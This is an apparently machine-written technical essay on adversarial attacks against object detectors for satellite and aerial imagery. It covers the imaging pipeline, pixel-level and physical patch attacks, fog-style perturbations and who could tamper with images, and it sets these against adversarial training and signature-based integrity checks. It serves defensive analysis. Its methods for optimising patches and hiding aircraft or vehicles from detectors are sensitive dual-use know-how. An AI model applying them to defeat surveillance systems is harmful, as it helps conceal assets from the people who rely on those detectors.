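# Which adversarial threat models fit satellite and aerial imagery

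## How overhead images are made and where an attacker can interfere

Overhead imagery consists of pictures of the ground taken from satellites, aircraft and drones. Planners, environmental agencies, economists and armed forces all use it, and they collect far more of it than people can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite imaging company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's pictures, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. So software examines the images first. An object detector is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that draws a box around each car, ship or aircraft it finds in an image.

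A carefully chosen change to a neural network's input, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can make the output wrong. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. With overhead images, an attacker can make the change at two points. A pixel-level attack alters the image data after the camera has recorded it. A physical attack alters the ground before the camera records it, with paint, nets, decoys or printed patterns. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* that changing pixels directly presumes full access to the images. An attacker on the ground does not need that access, but cannot control the many changes the pattern undergoes on its way to the detector.

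### From the ground to the analyst

Before a satellite photographs an aircraft on an airfield, people can alter only the scene on the ground, and the aircraft's owners are best placed to do so. They can repaint the aircraft, cover it with a net, lay printed sheets on or beside it, or park a dummy somewhere else. Du and colleagues tested a design for cars in which printed strips lie on the ground around the parking space, so the driver can park inside the pattern without modifying the car.

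The reflected light then crosses the atmosphere, where gases absorb part of it and thin cirrus cloud blurs the view (*Semi-supervised learning for marine anomaly detection on board satellites*, 2025). Nobody can control these effects precisely. An attacker can hide an aircraft with smoke or by waiting for an overcast day, but this hides it from people as much as from software.

The sensor converts light into numbers. Some satellites, such as WorldView-2, build up an image with rows of detectors as they move, while the SkySat satellites take ordinary frames, according to *Overview on the Generation and Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Satellite Images* (2022). High-resolution satellites typically have a panchromatic band, which records brightness without colour, and separate colour bands with coarser pixels. The operator can adjust gain and exposure. To interfere at this stage, an outsider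 would have to take control of the satellite or shine a light into its sensor.

Processing starts on board. The European Sentinel-2 satellites even out the responses of their detectors and then compress the data with a lossy method. *Unlocking the Use of Raw Multispectral Earth Observation Imagery* (2023) notes that no later step can compensate for the information lost. An attacker would need control of the satellite's software to change pixels at this stage. The satellite then sends the data to the ground by radio. For OCM-3, an Indian Earth-observation instrument, the ground station has to demodulate, decrypt and decompress the packets before any other processing, according to *Data Processing Chain and Products of EOS-06 OCM-3 Payload* (2024). Where an operator encrypts the link like this, an attacker would need the keys as well as the signal to substitute pixels in transit.

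Most of the reworking happens on the ground. Radiometric correction removes streaks and uneven brightness. Orthorectification uses a terrain model to move each point to where it would appear from directly overhead. The corrected points rarely fall on the old pixel grid, so the software resamples, calculating new pixel values from neighbouring old ones. Pansharpening merges the sharp panchromatic band with the coarser colour bands to make one sharp colour image. Some pipelines also adjust tone. For example, the one in *3D Surface Reconstruction From Multi-Date Satellite Images* (2021) filters out the darkest and brightest half per cent of values and raises the rest to the power 1/2.2.

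The people who could change pixels here are staff and contractors of the image supplier or its customer, or intruders in their systems. The stage at which they do it matters a lot, because later steps will stretch, average and rescale a delicate pattern inserted early, while one inserted at the very end reaches the detector intact. Laboratory experiments on pixel-level attacks usually assume that the attacker changes the final array of numbers that goes into the detector.

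A full satellite scene is too large for most detectors, so the software cuts it into tiles. *Explaining raw data complexity to improve satellite onboard processing* (2025) reports that many of the ships in its images lay across tile borders, which made them harder to detect. The organisation analysing the images chooses the grid, and an attacker on the ground cannot know where the borders will fall. The same study concerns detectors that run on the satellite itself. Running them there would remove the downlink and the ground station from the path between camera and detector, which would eliminate several places where an outsider might access the pixels. It would not prevent physical attacks, such as painting an object on the ground.

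A person usually reviews the detector's output. In Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's platform for intelligence and targeting, detections appear on the screen inside yellow boxes, and analysts review and validate the labels, according to CSIS. Not every product gets that check. Freedberg (2025) reported in *Breaking Defense* that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now puts a standard notice on products that no human has touched. Where people do check, they are more likely to catch false detections than missed ones. An analyst can look at a false box and reject it, but an aircraft that the detector missed has no box, so an analyst who works from the boxes has no particular reason to look at that part of the image.

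### Pixel size and viewing angle

Ground sample distance is the width of ground that one pixel covers. For a camera pointing straight down, it equals the camera's height above the ground times the width of one sensor pixel, divided by the focal length. Du and colleagues flew a drone at 60 m with a 24 mm lens and sensor pixels about 3.9 micrometres wide, which gives roughly 1 cm of ground per pixel before any resizing. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) works through an example at 5.6 cm. Photographs from crewed aircraft tend to be coarser. For example, each pixel covers 15 cm in the Cars Overhead With Context dataset, which several research groups use to train car detectors.

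The commercial WorldView and Airbus Pléiades Neo satellites offer 30 cm resolution, according to *商用衛星解析度達30公分 空軍基地機密無所遁形* (林, 2026). That was enough for analysts to work out the wingspan of the American B-21 bomber, about 152 feet, from a satellite picture of Edwards Air Force Base. The reseller Apollo Mapping's *Featured Product* page advertises a slightly finer 25 cm for the SuperView Neo constellation. Planet Labs photographs the world's land every day, but at 3 to 5 m. The last column below shows how many pixels long a 4.5 m car would be at each resolution.

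| Source of the image | Ground sample distance | Car length in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Drone at 60 m | about 1 cm | 450 |
| Drone, coarser example | 5.6 cm | 80 |
| Aerial photographs of cars | 15 cm | 30 |
| Sharpest commercial satellites | 25 to 30 cm | 15 to 18 |
| Planet's daily coverage | 3 to 5 m | about 1 |
| Sentinel-2, finest bands | 10 m | less than half |

"Overhead image" therefore covers pictures in which a car may be anything from a speck to hundreds of pixels long. A result from one end of the table may not hold at the other, if only because fine detail in a ground pattern disappears as each pixel covers a larger area.

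What the camera records also depends on the nadir angle, which is the angle between its line of sight and straight down. At zero, the camera records only the roofs of buildings. As the angle grows, their sides come into view and horizontal surfaces appear shorter in the direction of the tilt, in proportion to the cosine of the angle. A flat roof panel loses about 13 per cent of its apparent length at 30 degrees and half at 60. Orthorectification moves points to their correct map positions but cannot restore surfaces the camera didn't record.

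### What a detector outputs and how researchers score it

Much of the research on aerial patches uses YOLOv3, a detector from 2018. The network lays three grids of different resolutions over the image, and each cell of each grid proposes three boxes. For an input 416 pixels square, that makes 10,647 boxes, nearly all of them containing no object. Each box has four numbers for its position and size, and an objectness score between 0 and 1, which is the detector's confidence that the box contains an object. As *YOLOv3* (2018) describes, the training target for this score is 1 for the preset box that best overlaps a real object.

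The software then cleans up the boxes in two steps. It first discards boxes that score below a threshold, which was 0.5 in the experiments of Du and colleagues. Then, where several remaining boxes overlap on the same object, it keeps only the one with the highest score, a step called non-maximum suppression. Overlap is measured as intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. To hide a car, an attacker only has to push the score of every box around it below the threshold. A defender can get the car back by lowering the threshold, but this also causes more false alarms.

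The standard measure of a detector's quality is average precision. Precision is the share of the reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that the detector found. A box counts as right if its intersection over union with a real object reaches some level, often 0.50. Lowering the threshold step by step raises recall and usually costs precision, and average precision is the area under the resulting curve:

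$$AP = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

where $p(r)$ is the precision at recall $r$. The mean over all object classes is mean average precision, or mAP. The car detector that Du and colleagues attacked had an mAP of 0.50 on its test images, which they describe as on par with YOLOv3 on everyday photographs.

Average precision can miss the effect of an attack because it depends only on how the detector ranks its boxes. A pattern that halved every score in an image would leave it unchanged, but could make a system with a fixed score threshold miss every car. Du and colleagues therefore measure how much the scores fall. If a car scores $s$ without the patch and $\tilde{s}$ with it, the reduction is $(s-\tilde{s})/s$, and the mean over all cars is the average objectness reduction rate. Other studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the wrong output.

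Any of these numbers can mislead, because even a sheet of plain cardboard on a car roof hides part of the car. A size-matched control is an unoptimised object with the same dimensions as the patch, and the difference between their results is the effect of the pattern. Shrestha and colleagues use size-matched controls throughout, although those in their main comparisons are optimised. They found that most of the raw attack success against their detectors came from the presence of an applied object, which is a good reason to be suspicious of uncontrolled success rates.

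### Describing an attacker

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning in much the same way, by goal, capability and knowledge.

An attack on a detector usually aims either to hide a real object or to create a false one. Both ideas come from work on road signs. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) calls them the disappearance attack and the creation attack, and *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) calls them the hiding attack and the appearing attack. Research on aerial imagery has mostly focused on hiding. For instance, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) defines the goal as lowering the objectness score until the detector misses the vehicle or reports it with much less confidence.

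Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model and can calculate how its output responds to each input pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and read the model's outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker designs the pattern on a substitute model and uses it against the real one. Most patch studies assume white-box access, which Du and colleagues justify on the grounds that the defender may be running a detector built from public code and that full knowledge is the worst case. The second reason is stronger for a classified system, but it also means that white-box success rates overstate what a less informed attacker would achieve.

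Pixel-level and physical attacks differ in capability, meaning what the attacker can change. NIST's list of capabilities has a single entry, control of testing data, for changes to the inputs of a finished model, and treats physically realisable attacks separately as a type of evasion. That may be enough for road cameras or face recognition. With satellites, a spacecraft, a radio link and a ground station stand between the object and the data, and an attacker may well control one end and have no access to the other. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who controls only external objects, and not the sensors or the data pipeline, more realistic.

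### Small changes, patches and patterns that survive photography

Most research on adversarial examples deals with norm-bounded perturbations. The attacker may touch every pixel, but the size of the total change has to stay under a limit called epsilon. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing*, write the allowed set around an image $x$ as

$$B(x,\epsilon) = \{x+\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

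where $\delta$ is the change and $p$ selects the way of measuring it. With $p=0$ the measure counts the altered pixels, with $p=2$ it is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images, and with $p=\infty$ it is the largest change to any single value. An $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, a common choice, lets each colour value move by at most 8 of its 255 steps. The usual way to find a damaging change is projected gradient descent: calculate which direction of change for each pixel increases the model's error, take a small step that way, pull the result back inside the allowed set if it has strayed, and repeat.

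An adversarial patch is confined to one region of the image but can change that region completely. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made no attempt to hide the change and used whatever colours worked best. They optimised the patch over many pictures, positions, sizes and rotations at once, so that a single printed sticker would make a classifier report a toaster in new scenes. They note that a universal patch like this has to be considerably larger than one made for a single known image.

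An attacker on the ground has to put the pattern in place before the satellite arrives, so they can't fit it to a particular image. The sun angle, haze, viewing direction and the car's position in the frame are not yet fixed.

The standard answer is expectation over transformation, from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They had noticed that ordinary adversarial examples often stop working after a slight rotation or a change of light. So they put those variations inside the optimisation. At each step the computer draws random transformations $t$ from a chosen distribution $T$, applies them to the candidate $x'$, and improves its average performance:

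$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))\right]$$

with a penalty for straying too far from the original in appearance. Over 1,000 test images the resulting examples produced the attacker's chosen label in 96.4 per cent of random transformations on average. For textures on simulated three-dimensional objects the figure was 83.4 per cent. Of the two objects that the researchers 3D-printed and photographed 100 times each, a turtle registered as a rifle in 82 per cent of the photographs and a baseball as an espresso in 59 per cent. These are indoor objects at close range, so the percentages say little about satellites, but the method is the one that aerial studies adopted.

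In the version of Du and colleagues, the computer pastes the patch onto cars in training photographs and varies its size, its rotation (up to 20 degrees either way), its brightness, its contrast and its noise, and in some runs adds synthetic rain, snow or fog. It then adjusts the patch $P$ to make this quantity small:

$$\max(\text{objectness scores}) + a \cdot \text{NPS}(P) + b \cdot \text{TV}(P)$$

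The non-printability score, NPS, grows when the patch contains colours far from those a printer can produce. Total variation, TV, grows when neighbouring pixels differ sharply. The constants $a$ and $b$ weight these two terms, and Woo and Lee use 0.01 and 2.5.

When researchers paste a patch into an image digitally and never print it, they are simulating a physical attack. How realistic the simulation is depends on whether the chosen transformations resemble what happens between the ground and the detector. Pasted patches can look unrealistic. *ARMOR* (2026) describes the digital patch as high-resolution and acting like a light source, whereas a printed patch is coarser and reflects the light around it.

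### Where the threat model enters training

The main defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked examples with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

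Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change to each image that increases the loss the most. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses parameters that keep the loss low under that attack. In practice, each round of training runs projected gradient descent on a batch of images and then updates the model on the altered images.

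The set $S$ contains the changes that the attacker may make. Mądry and colleagues say that it "formalizes the manipulative power of the adversary", and nothing else in the formula describes what the attacker can change. A model that reaches a low value is robust to the changes in $S$, but may not be robust to others. NIST lists lower accuracy on clean data and more computation among the usual drawbacks of making a model robust. Even within $S$, robustness can be limited. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, classified only 46 per cent of images correctly under their strongest white-box attacks. A defender who picks a needlessly large or irrelevant $S$ gives up accuracy and computing time to protect against attacks that nobody will make.

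For a pattern on the ground the formula needs more than a new $S$. Let $A(x,p,t)$ be the image that results when pattern $p$ lies in scene $x$ under viewing conditions $t$. The attacker has to settle on $p$ before knowing $x$ or $t$, so the maximum moves outside the average:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{p \in P} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,t}\left[L(\theta, A(x,p,t), y)\right]$$

where $P$ is now the set of patterns that someone could make and put in place. With the same set of patterns, an attacker who must commit in advance can never do more damage than one who chooses afresh for every image. But the sets are not the same. A patch turns a few pixels from black to white, far beyond any small epsilon. A norm-bounded change can adjust every pixel in the scene by a hair, which no one with a printer could do.

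A model that is robust to every change in one set is also robust to every change in any smaller set it contains. An attacker with unlimited control over the pixels could imitate any physical attack, but could also replace the aircraft with bare concrete, and no amount of training will make a detector find an object that is no longer in the data. Sets of pixel changes and physical changes that are small enough to be worth training on overlap little or not at all, so robustness to either one does not guarantee robustness to the other. Someone defending an overhead detector therefore has to choose which set to train on and test how well the resulting robustness carries over to attacks from another.

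## Experiments that alter pixels directly, and who could do so

Most experiments with pixel-level attacks on overhead imagery target scene classifiers, which give a whole picture a single label, such as "airport" or "forest". According to the review by Xu and colleagues, this work began in 2018, when Czaja and colleagues showed that satellite images have adversarial examples too. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) lists sixteen attacks on remote-sensing classifiers, fourteen of which change pixels across the whole image. It also lists fifteen attacks on overhead detectors, of which twelve are patches and none changes pixels across the whole image. Most of the pixel-level evidence therefore concerns labeling scenes rather than finding vehicles or aircraft, so the few results on detectors deserve more weight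 here than their number suggests.

### Results on classifiers

Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, looked for changes that would fool networks the attacker had never seen. They trained a substitute network and averaged ten training pictures from different categories into a blend that belongs to no category in particular. Then they adjusted the target picture until the substitute's early layers responded to it much as they did to the blend. Different networks tend to compute similar things in their early layers, mostly local detail, so a change that disturbs those layers in one network has a fair chance of disturbing them in another. The quantity they increased was

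$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{mix} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{ce}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{mix}$ grows as the picture's early features approach those of the blend, $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ is the substitute's ordinary classification error, and $\beta$ is a small weight. A variant called Mixcut stitches strips of the ten pictures together instead of averaging them.

One experiment used the Mixcut attack and a small network, ResNet18, to alter 1,050 pictures from the UC Merced collection (30 cm per pixel, 21 land-use classes) and 5,000 from AID, a Google Earth collection with 30 classes. On UC Merced, ResNet18's own accuracy fell from 95.9 to 3.0 per cent. The accuracy of fifteen other networks fell from between 90 and 98 per cent on the clean pictures to between 17 and 41 per cent on the altered ones. On AID, their accuracy fell to between 6 and 23 per cent. Ordinary gradient steps computed on ResNet18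 transferred much less well. They caused another network, Inception-v3, to misclassify 32 per cent of the UC Merced pictures, compared with 64 per cent for Mixcut.

The "universal" in Xu and Ghamisi's title means that one altered picture works on many networks. Each picture still needs its own change, so this differs from a universal patch. The attacker also knew more than the description suggests, because Xu and Ghamisi trained the substitute network on the same dataset that the victim networks were presumably trained on. The size of the changes is hard to compare with other work. They set both the perturbation level and the step size to 1 and ran five steps, but their published algorithm does not clip the total change to a limit.

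They also attacked networks that label every pixel by land cover. On aerial photographs of Vaihingen in Germany, at 9 cm per pixel, the mean F1 score of one such network, U-Net, fell from 83.6 to 16.1. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 100 is perfect.) On satellite images of Zurich, at 62 cm per pixel, the score fell less, from 80.8 to 56.6. Each test set had just five images, so the difference between the two cities may not mean much.

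Mei and colleagues tested 23 classifiers on AID with five standard attacks. AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks, had full knowledge of each model and reduced even the most robust classifier to below 0.05 per cent accuracy. An attack using a single gradient step left most classifiers above 50 per cent at the smallest of three step sizes, but larger steps took most of them below 30. Small single-step changes did almost nothing to models other than the one they were made for. Changes made on convolutional networks carried over poorly to transformers, a newer design, and vice versa. All sixteen networks in Xu and Ghamisi's accuracy comparison were convolutional, so their high transfer rates may not hold for a system built on a transformer.

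### Results on detectors

Mei and colleagues used only patches against their 20 detectors. Chan-Hon-Tong, Lenczner and Plyer (2021), in *Demotivate adversarial defense in remote sensing*, tried small changes to every pixel. They trained SSD, a detector from 2016, on three public collections of grey-scale overhead images, using either a VGG or a ResNet network to extract features. The attack was a single gradient step that changed each pixel by at most 2 of its 255 levels. They counted a detection as correct if its centre was within 1.5 m of the object's true centre, and scored each detector by the geometric mean of precision and recall, shown here out of 100.

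| Collection | Object size in pixels | VGG, clean | VGG, attacked | ResNet, clean | ResNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VEDAI | 32 | 53 | 30 | 39 | 22 |
| DFC | 48 | 66 | 51 | 60 | 24 |
| ISPRS | 64 | 78 | 66 | 80 | 50 |

A change that nobody would see lowered these detectors' scores by 12 to 36 points. The loss was largest for the smallest objects with VGG but not with ResNet, and the collections differ in more than object size. The attack took only a single step, which makes it weak, so an intruder with time to run many steps could probably do more damage than the table shows.

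*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) uses the same limit of 2/255 to test software that compares two pictures of one place taken on different dates. The main attack takes ten steps of projected gradient descent. The study compares it with two disturbances that aren't designed to cause errors: random noise within the same limit and a shift of up to one pixel in each direction. Detector studies would benefit from the same controls. Images rarely line up perfectly, so if a one-pixel shift did as much damage as the attack, the operator would have a problem even without an attacker.

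Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, pasted patches into stored images before they tried printed ones in a desert. As a control, they also pasted in patches of random pixels of the same size. For a detector trained on Cars Overhead With Context, mean average precision fell from 0.45 to 0.40 with a random patch 160 pixels wide and to 0.19 with an optimised one. At 320 pixels, it fell to 0.27 with a random patch and 0.00 with an optimised one, so the patch's size alone explained a good part of the loss at that width.

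The results differed for a detector of military vehicles in drone pictures, where the smaller optimised patch cut average precision from 0.71 to 0.14 but average recall only from 0.77 to 0.74. The detector still found the vehicles, but the patch caused it to draw false boxes around them. An attacker trying to hide a vehicle would therefore have failed, despite the drop in average precision.

At 15 cm per pixel, a patch 160 pixels wide would cover 24 m of ground, about five car lengths. Someone could in principle lay out a sheet that big, but it would almost certainly be noticed. Digitally pasting a patch of that size into images like these therefore gives better evidence about an attacker who can edit the image files than about one on the ground.

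Research on detectors has continued, but leans towards attacks described as physical. *ColorFD* (2026) presents a physical attack that hides aircraft from detectors and needs no access to the model's internals. The test used 100 pictures from DIOR, a public collection. These pictures contain 407 aircraft, between about 30 and 300 pixels across. The test simulates repainting the aircraft by changing pixels in the stored pictures.

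### Fog that fits one photograph

Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, disguise a pixel-level attack as weather. Their method, FogFool, starts with Perlin noise, a random texture that graphics programmers use for clouds and smoke. It adds six layers of this noise, each with twice the detail and half the strength of the one before, to make a fog mask $C$. It then mixes the mask with white and with the original picture $x$. With their settings, and pixel values running from 0 to 1, the result is

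$$x_{adv} = 0.6\,(0.8\,C + 0.2) + 0.4\,x$$

In each of 20 rounds, the computer calculates how each value in the mask affects the classifier's error, moves the value by 1/255 in the direction that increases the error, and blurs the mask slightly so that it still looks like fog.

They attacked eight convolutional classifiers on UC Merced and on 30,800 pictures from the larger NWPU-RESISC45 collection, excluding its "cloud" class. The classifiers' accuracy on unaltered pictures ranged from 88 to 96 per cent. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the fog changed the classification of 96.8 per cent of the correctly classified UC Merced pictures and 99.96 per cent of the NWPU ones. Projected gradient descent did slightly better on both.

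Plain fog of the same density did much less harm. With the blending coefficient at 0.6 or below and no optimisation, most models kept over 90 per cent of their clean accuracy. The optimisation therefore did the damage, and the formula limits how much it can add. Twenty steps of 1/255 can change a mask value by at most 20/255, and the mask contributes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of each final pixel. The optimised picture therefore differs from one with equally blurred plain fog by no more than about 9.6/255 at any pixel. The fog as a whole is a large, visible change, but the harmful part is about the size of an ordinary norm-bounded perturbation and is fitted just as closely to one picture.

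A ground attacker could not reproduce this. A UC Merced picture covers a square about 78 m across, and the attacker would have to control the density of real fog metre by metre to fit a picture that had not yet been taken. A smoke generator produces something much closer to the plain fog.

FogFool suits an intruder who can edit stored images but expects them to be inspected or processed afterwards. A person who opens an altered image sees haze, which is common and could explain a poor result. The pattern also survives some processing better than fine noise does. After a smoothing filter, FogFool still fooled one network, DenseNet121, on 68.3 per cent of images, compared with 23.8 per cent for projected gradient descent. JPEG compression at quality 50 removed most of FogFool's advantage, reducing its success rate against ResNet50 to 30.1 per cent and AutoAttack's to 28.1 per cent.

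FogFool's advantage against unknown models is also uneven. Zhuang and colleagues generated the fog using three networks and tested it on five others. On NWPU it succeeded 83.7 per cent of the time on average, against 76.3 per cent for the best rival method. On UC Merced the averages were 51.6 and 50.6 per cent, and the small lead came from a very large one on AlexNet, a network from 2012. A conventional attack did better on three of the five networks.

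A weather record, or another satellite's picture from the same morning, could expose FogFool's fake fog by showing that the sky was clear. As a test, FogFool belongs with the other pixel-level attacks. It is a poor measure of how well a model handles natural fog, since plain fog of the same density did little harm.

### Who could get at the pixels

*PBCAT* (2025), a paper on training detectors to resist patches, says that norm-bounded changes to a whole image are generally considered physically infeasible, so the attacker has to alter the image files. The attacker also has to know something about the detector. According to *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025), even attacks that use a substitute model usually assume that the attacker has some of the training or validation data and can see the target's predictions. Few people in the imaging chain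 have access to both the files and this information.

An insider at the organisation that runs the detector comes closest to the laboratory attacker. They may be able to copy the model, compute the change without time pressure and insert it into the final tiles, after every other processing step. An insider at the image supplier can alter the pixels but may not know which detector the customer uses or how the image will be rescaled and tiled.

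Someone who breaks into a ground station has the same difficulty, and usually has to alter the image even earlier, with more processing still to come. That processing can weaken an attack. In the JPEG results above, compression cut the success of projected gradient descent against ResNet50 from 100 per cent to 21.6 per cent. In an example from Hartnett and colleagues, shrinking either a pasted patch or the background to 89.5 per cent of its size removed the patch's effect. An attacker could include the later steps in the optimisation, as expectation over transformation does for printed patterns, but would first have to find out what they were.

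A cloud store is a better place to interfere if it holds finished products, because these undergo little further processing. But if several customers download the same image and run different detectors on it, a change made for one model may not affect the others, and customers who compare results will notice the discrepancy.

Hartnett and colleagues consider interception between two organisations the more relevant case. They describe one service that collects images and a second that analyses them, with an attacker who adds adversarial noise while the files travel between the two. This attacker has a reason to alter pixels, because they can change what the detector receives but cannot control the detector or edit its list of detections. They would need a good substitute for the second service's model, and would have to compute a new change for each image before anyone noticed a delay. Hartnett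 and colleagues present this as a hypothetical and cite no case of it.

Images can also reach an analyst through a third party, such as a reseller, a partner government or a social media account. A third party who alters an image does not have to break into any system, because the recipient accepts the file willingly and may have no original to compare it with. Falsified satellite pictures that circulate in public are one example, although most forgers have little use for adversarial noise. They want people to believe there is a crater or an empty hangar, so they have to paint one in or generate the whole scene. A detector that reports an empty hangar in the forged picture is correct about what the picture shows, so robustness training would not help, and the analyst has to check where the picture came from.

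The experiments show how much damage altered pixels can do once someone has this access. Because they do not measure how often anyone gets it, a high success rate in the laboratory is not evidence that the attack is likely.

### Easier options for an intruder

Gilmer and four colleagues made the general objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). As Hartnett and colleagues summarise it, many of the attackers in this literature are unrealistic or contrived, because simpler methods would serve them better. In the standard example, a carefully designed sticker on a stop sign might fool a car's camera, but so would putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down.

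Hartnett and colleagues apply this to overhead imagery, arguing that someone who has broken into the defender's network could probably take "far more destructive actions" than adding noise to pictures. Such an intruder could delete the image of the airfield, replace it with last month's, digitally paint concrete over the aircraft, raise the detector's score threshold, or remove one line from the list of detections. Most of these actions require no knowledge of neural networks, and all of them work whatever model the defender has trained.

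Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues doubt the threat for other reasons. They say most remote-sensing applications, such as land-cover mapping, are neither real-time nor safety-critical, and that an attack would require very large physical changes. The first reason does not cover military uses. The second applies to attackers on the ground, but not to an intruder who alters pixels directly.

Adversarial noise has an advantage over cruder tampering mainly when people look at the images closely enough to spot retouching but not closely enough to count the aircraft themselves. A small change may go unnoticed where a missing file would leave a gap in the archive, or where an old image substituted for a new one would have the wrong shadows. But painting out the aircraft can also be discreet, and it fools people as well as software, while noise leaves the aircraft in plain view.

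Analysts who work from the detector's boxes can easily overlook an aircraft without one, but an analyst who knows the airfield and expects six bombers would catch the omission. The attack is therefore most useful where there are many images and little human checking, and much less useful against a few sites that people watch closely.

Pixel-level attacks can still make good tests even if nobody would carry them out, because they are easy to run, repeat and specify exactly, and can expose weaknesses that random noise does not. But the results of Mei and colleagues suggest limits. An attack that cuts every classifier's accuracy below 0.05 per cent cannot help anyone choose between them. Weaker attacks do separate the models, but the order depends on the attack. A vision transformer did best against the smallest single-step attack, while a convolutional network, ResNeXt-50, did best against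 projected gradient descent. Because the ranking changes between pixel-level attacks, it is a weak basis for predicting which model will do best against paint or printed sheets.

The objection is strong when an intruder controls the defender's systems, because that person can change the detector's output directly. It is weaker when the attacker can only alter images in transit, though the defender has an easier remedy for that attack than a more robust detector.

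### Signatures and integrity checks

The remedy is to check that the pixels have not changed since a trusted party last handled them. The supplier uses a cryptographic hash function to compute a short string, called a digest, from the image file. Changing one pixel by one level gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. The supplier then signs the digest with a private key and sends the signature with the image. The analysis service recomputes the digest from the file it received and uses the supplier's public key to check the signature against it. If the check fails, the service rejects the image before it reaches the detector.

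This check catches a perturbation of 2/255 as reliably as a painted-out aircraft, whatever model the change was designed to fool. It requires no retraining and does not reduce the detector's accuracy on clean images. Encrypting the link is not quite a substitute, because encryption alone hides the contents without proving who sent them or that they arrived unaltered. Many modern protocols both encrypt and authenticate the data.

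Legitimate processing also changes pixels, so orthorectification, pansharpening and tiling all invalidate a signature made on the original file. Each organisation in the chain therefore has to verify the file it receives, process it, and sign the result, ideally with a record of the input's digest and the steps applied. Signing should start as close to the sensor as possible, because a signature added at the supplier's office cannot reveal a change made earlier at the ground station.

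An intruder could also get past a signature check by resending a genuine, signed image of the airfield from a day when it was empty. To prevent that, the supplier has to sign the time and place of capture together with the pixels, and the recipient has to check that both match its order. Numbering the files or sending a signed list of them will reveal deletions but won't restore the missing images.

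Insiders are harder to stop. An employee who holds the signing key can sign an altered picture, and someone who controls the analysis computer can change the tiles after the signature check or turn the check off. Splitting authority over the keys, logging every use of them and keeping an untouched copy of the archive elsewhere all make tampering riskier for the insider. These ordinary security measures also protect the detector's settings and list of results, which robustness training does not.

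Pictures from unknown third parties usually arrive without a digital signature, and a screenshot would not preserve one. The analyst can instead ask the satellite operator for the original or compare the picture with another satellite's image from about the same date. A physical attack passes all of these checks, because a correctly signed photograph of a painted aircraft still accurately records what was on the ground.

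## Calculating how much of a ground pattern reaches the detector

A detector receives a pattern on a roof or runway only through the camera's image, and geometry determines much of how the pattern appears there. Simple calculations give an upper limit on how much of the pattern can reach any detector. Only experiments can show whether the part that gets through is enough to fool a model.

### Pattern cells and pixels

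The computer designs a patch as a grid of coloured cells. Suppose the grid has $R$ cells along a side that measures $s$ metres when printed, and each image pixel covers $g$ metres of ground. Shrestha and colleagues give the number of cells that fall across one pixel as

$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

When $\rho$ is greater than 1, each pixel records an average of several cells. A camera can record light and dark stripes no finer than one pixel wide. Finer stripes blend into an even tone or show up as a false, coarser pattern, whose position depends on how the stripes line up with the pixels.

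The decal that Shrestha and colleagues designed has 256 cells along a 2.0 m side. At 5.6 cm per pixel, each pixel spans $\rho$ = 256 × 0.056 / 2.0 = 7.17 cells along each side, so it averages about 51 cells in total. The design contains 196,608 adjustable colour values, but the decal is only 36 pixels wide in the image, which can record only about 3,800 values for it. Shrestha and colleagues blur the pattern by a matching amount during optimisation so that its effect does not depend on detail the camera will lose.

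At 30 cm per pixel, $\rho$ rises to 38.4. Each pixel blends nearly 1,500 cells, and the decal is less than 7 pixels wide, so it can hold only about 130 colour values. A sharper printer would not help, because it raises $R$ without changing the pixels, so the attacker's only option is to make the pattern bigger.

The roof patch that Du and colleagues printed measures 1.189 by 0.841 m, the size of an A0 sheet, and has 200 by 160 cells. The table shows how much of it would reach the image at different resolutions.

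| Ground sample distance | Patch size in pixels | Pixels covered | Cells blended into each pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 119 × 84 | 10,000 | 3 |
| 5.6 cm | 21 × 15 | 319 | 100 |
| 15 cm | 8 × 6 | 44 | 720 |
| 30 cm | 4 × 3 | 11 | 2,880 |

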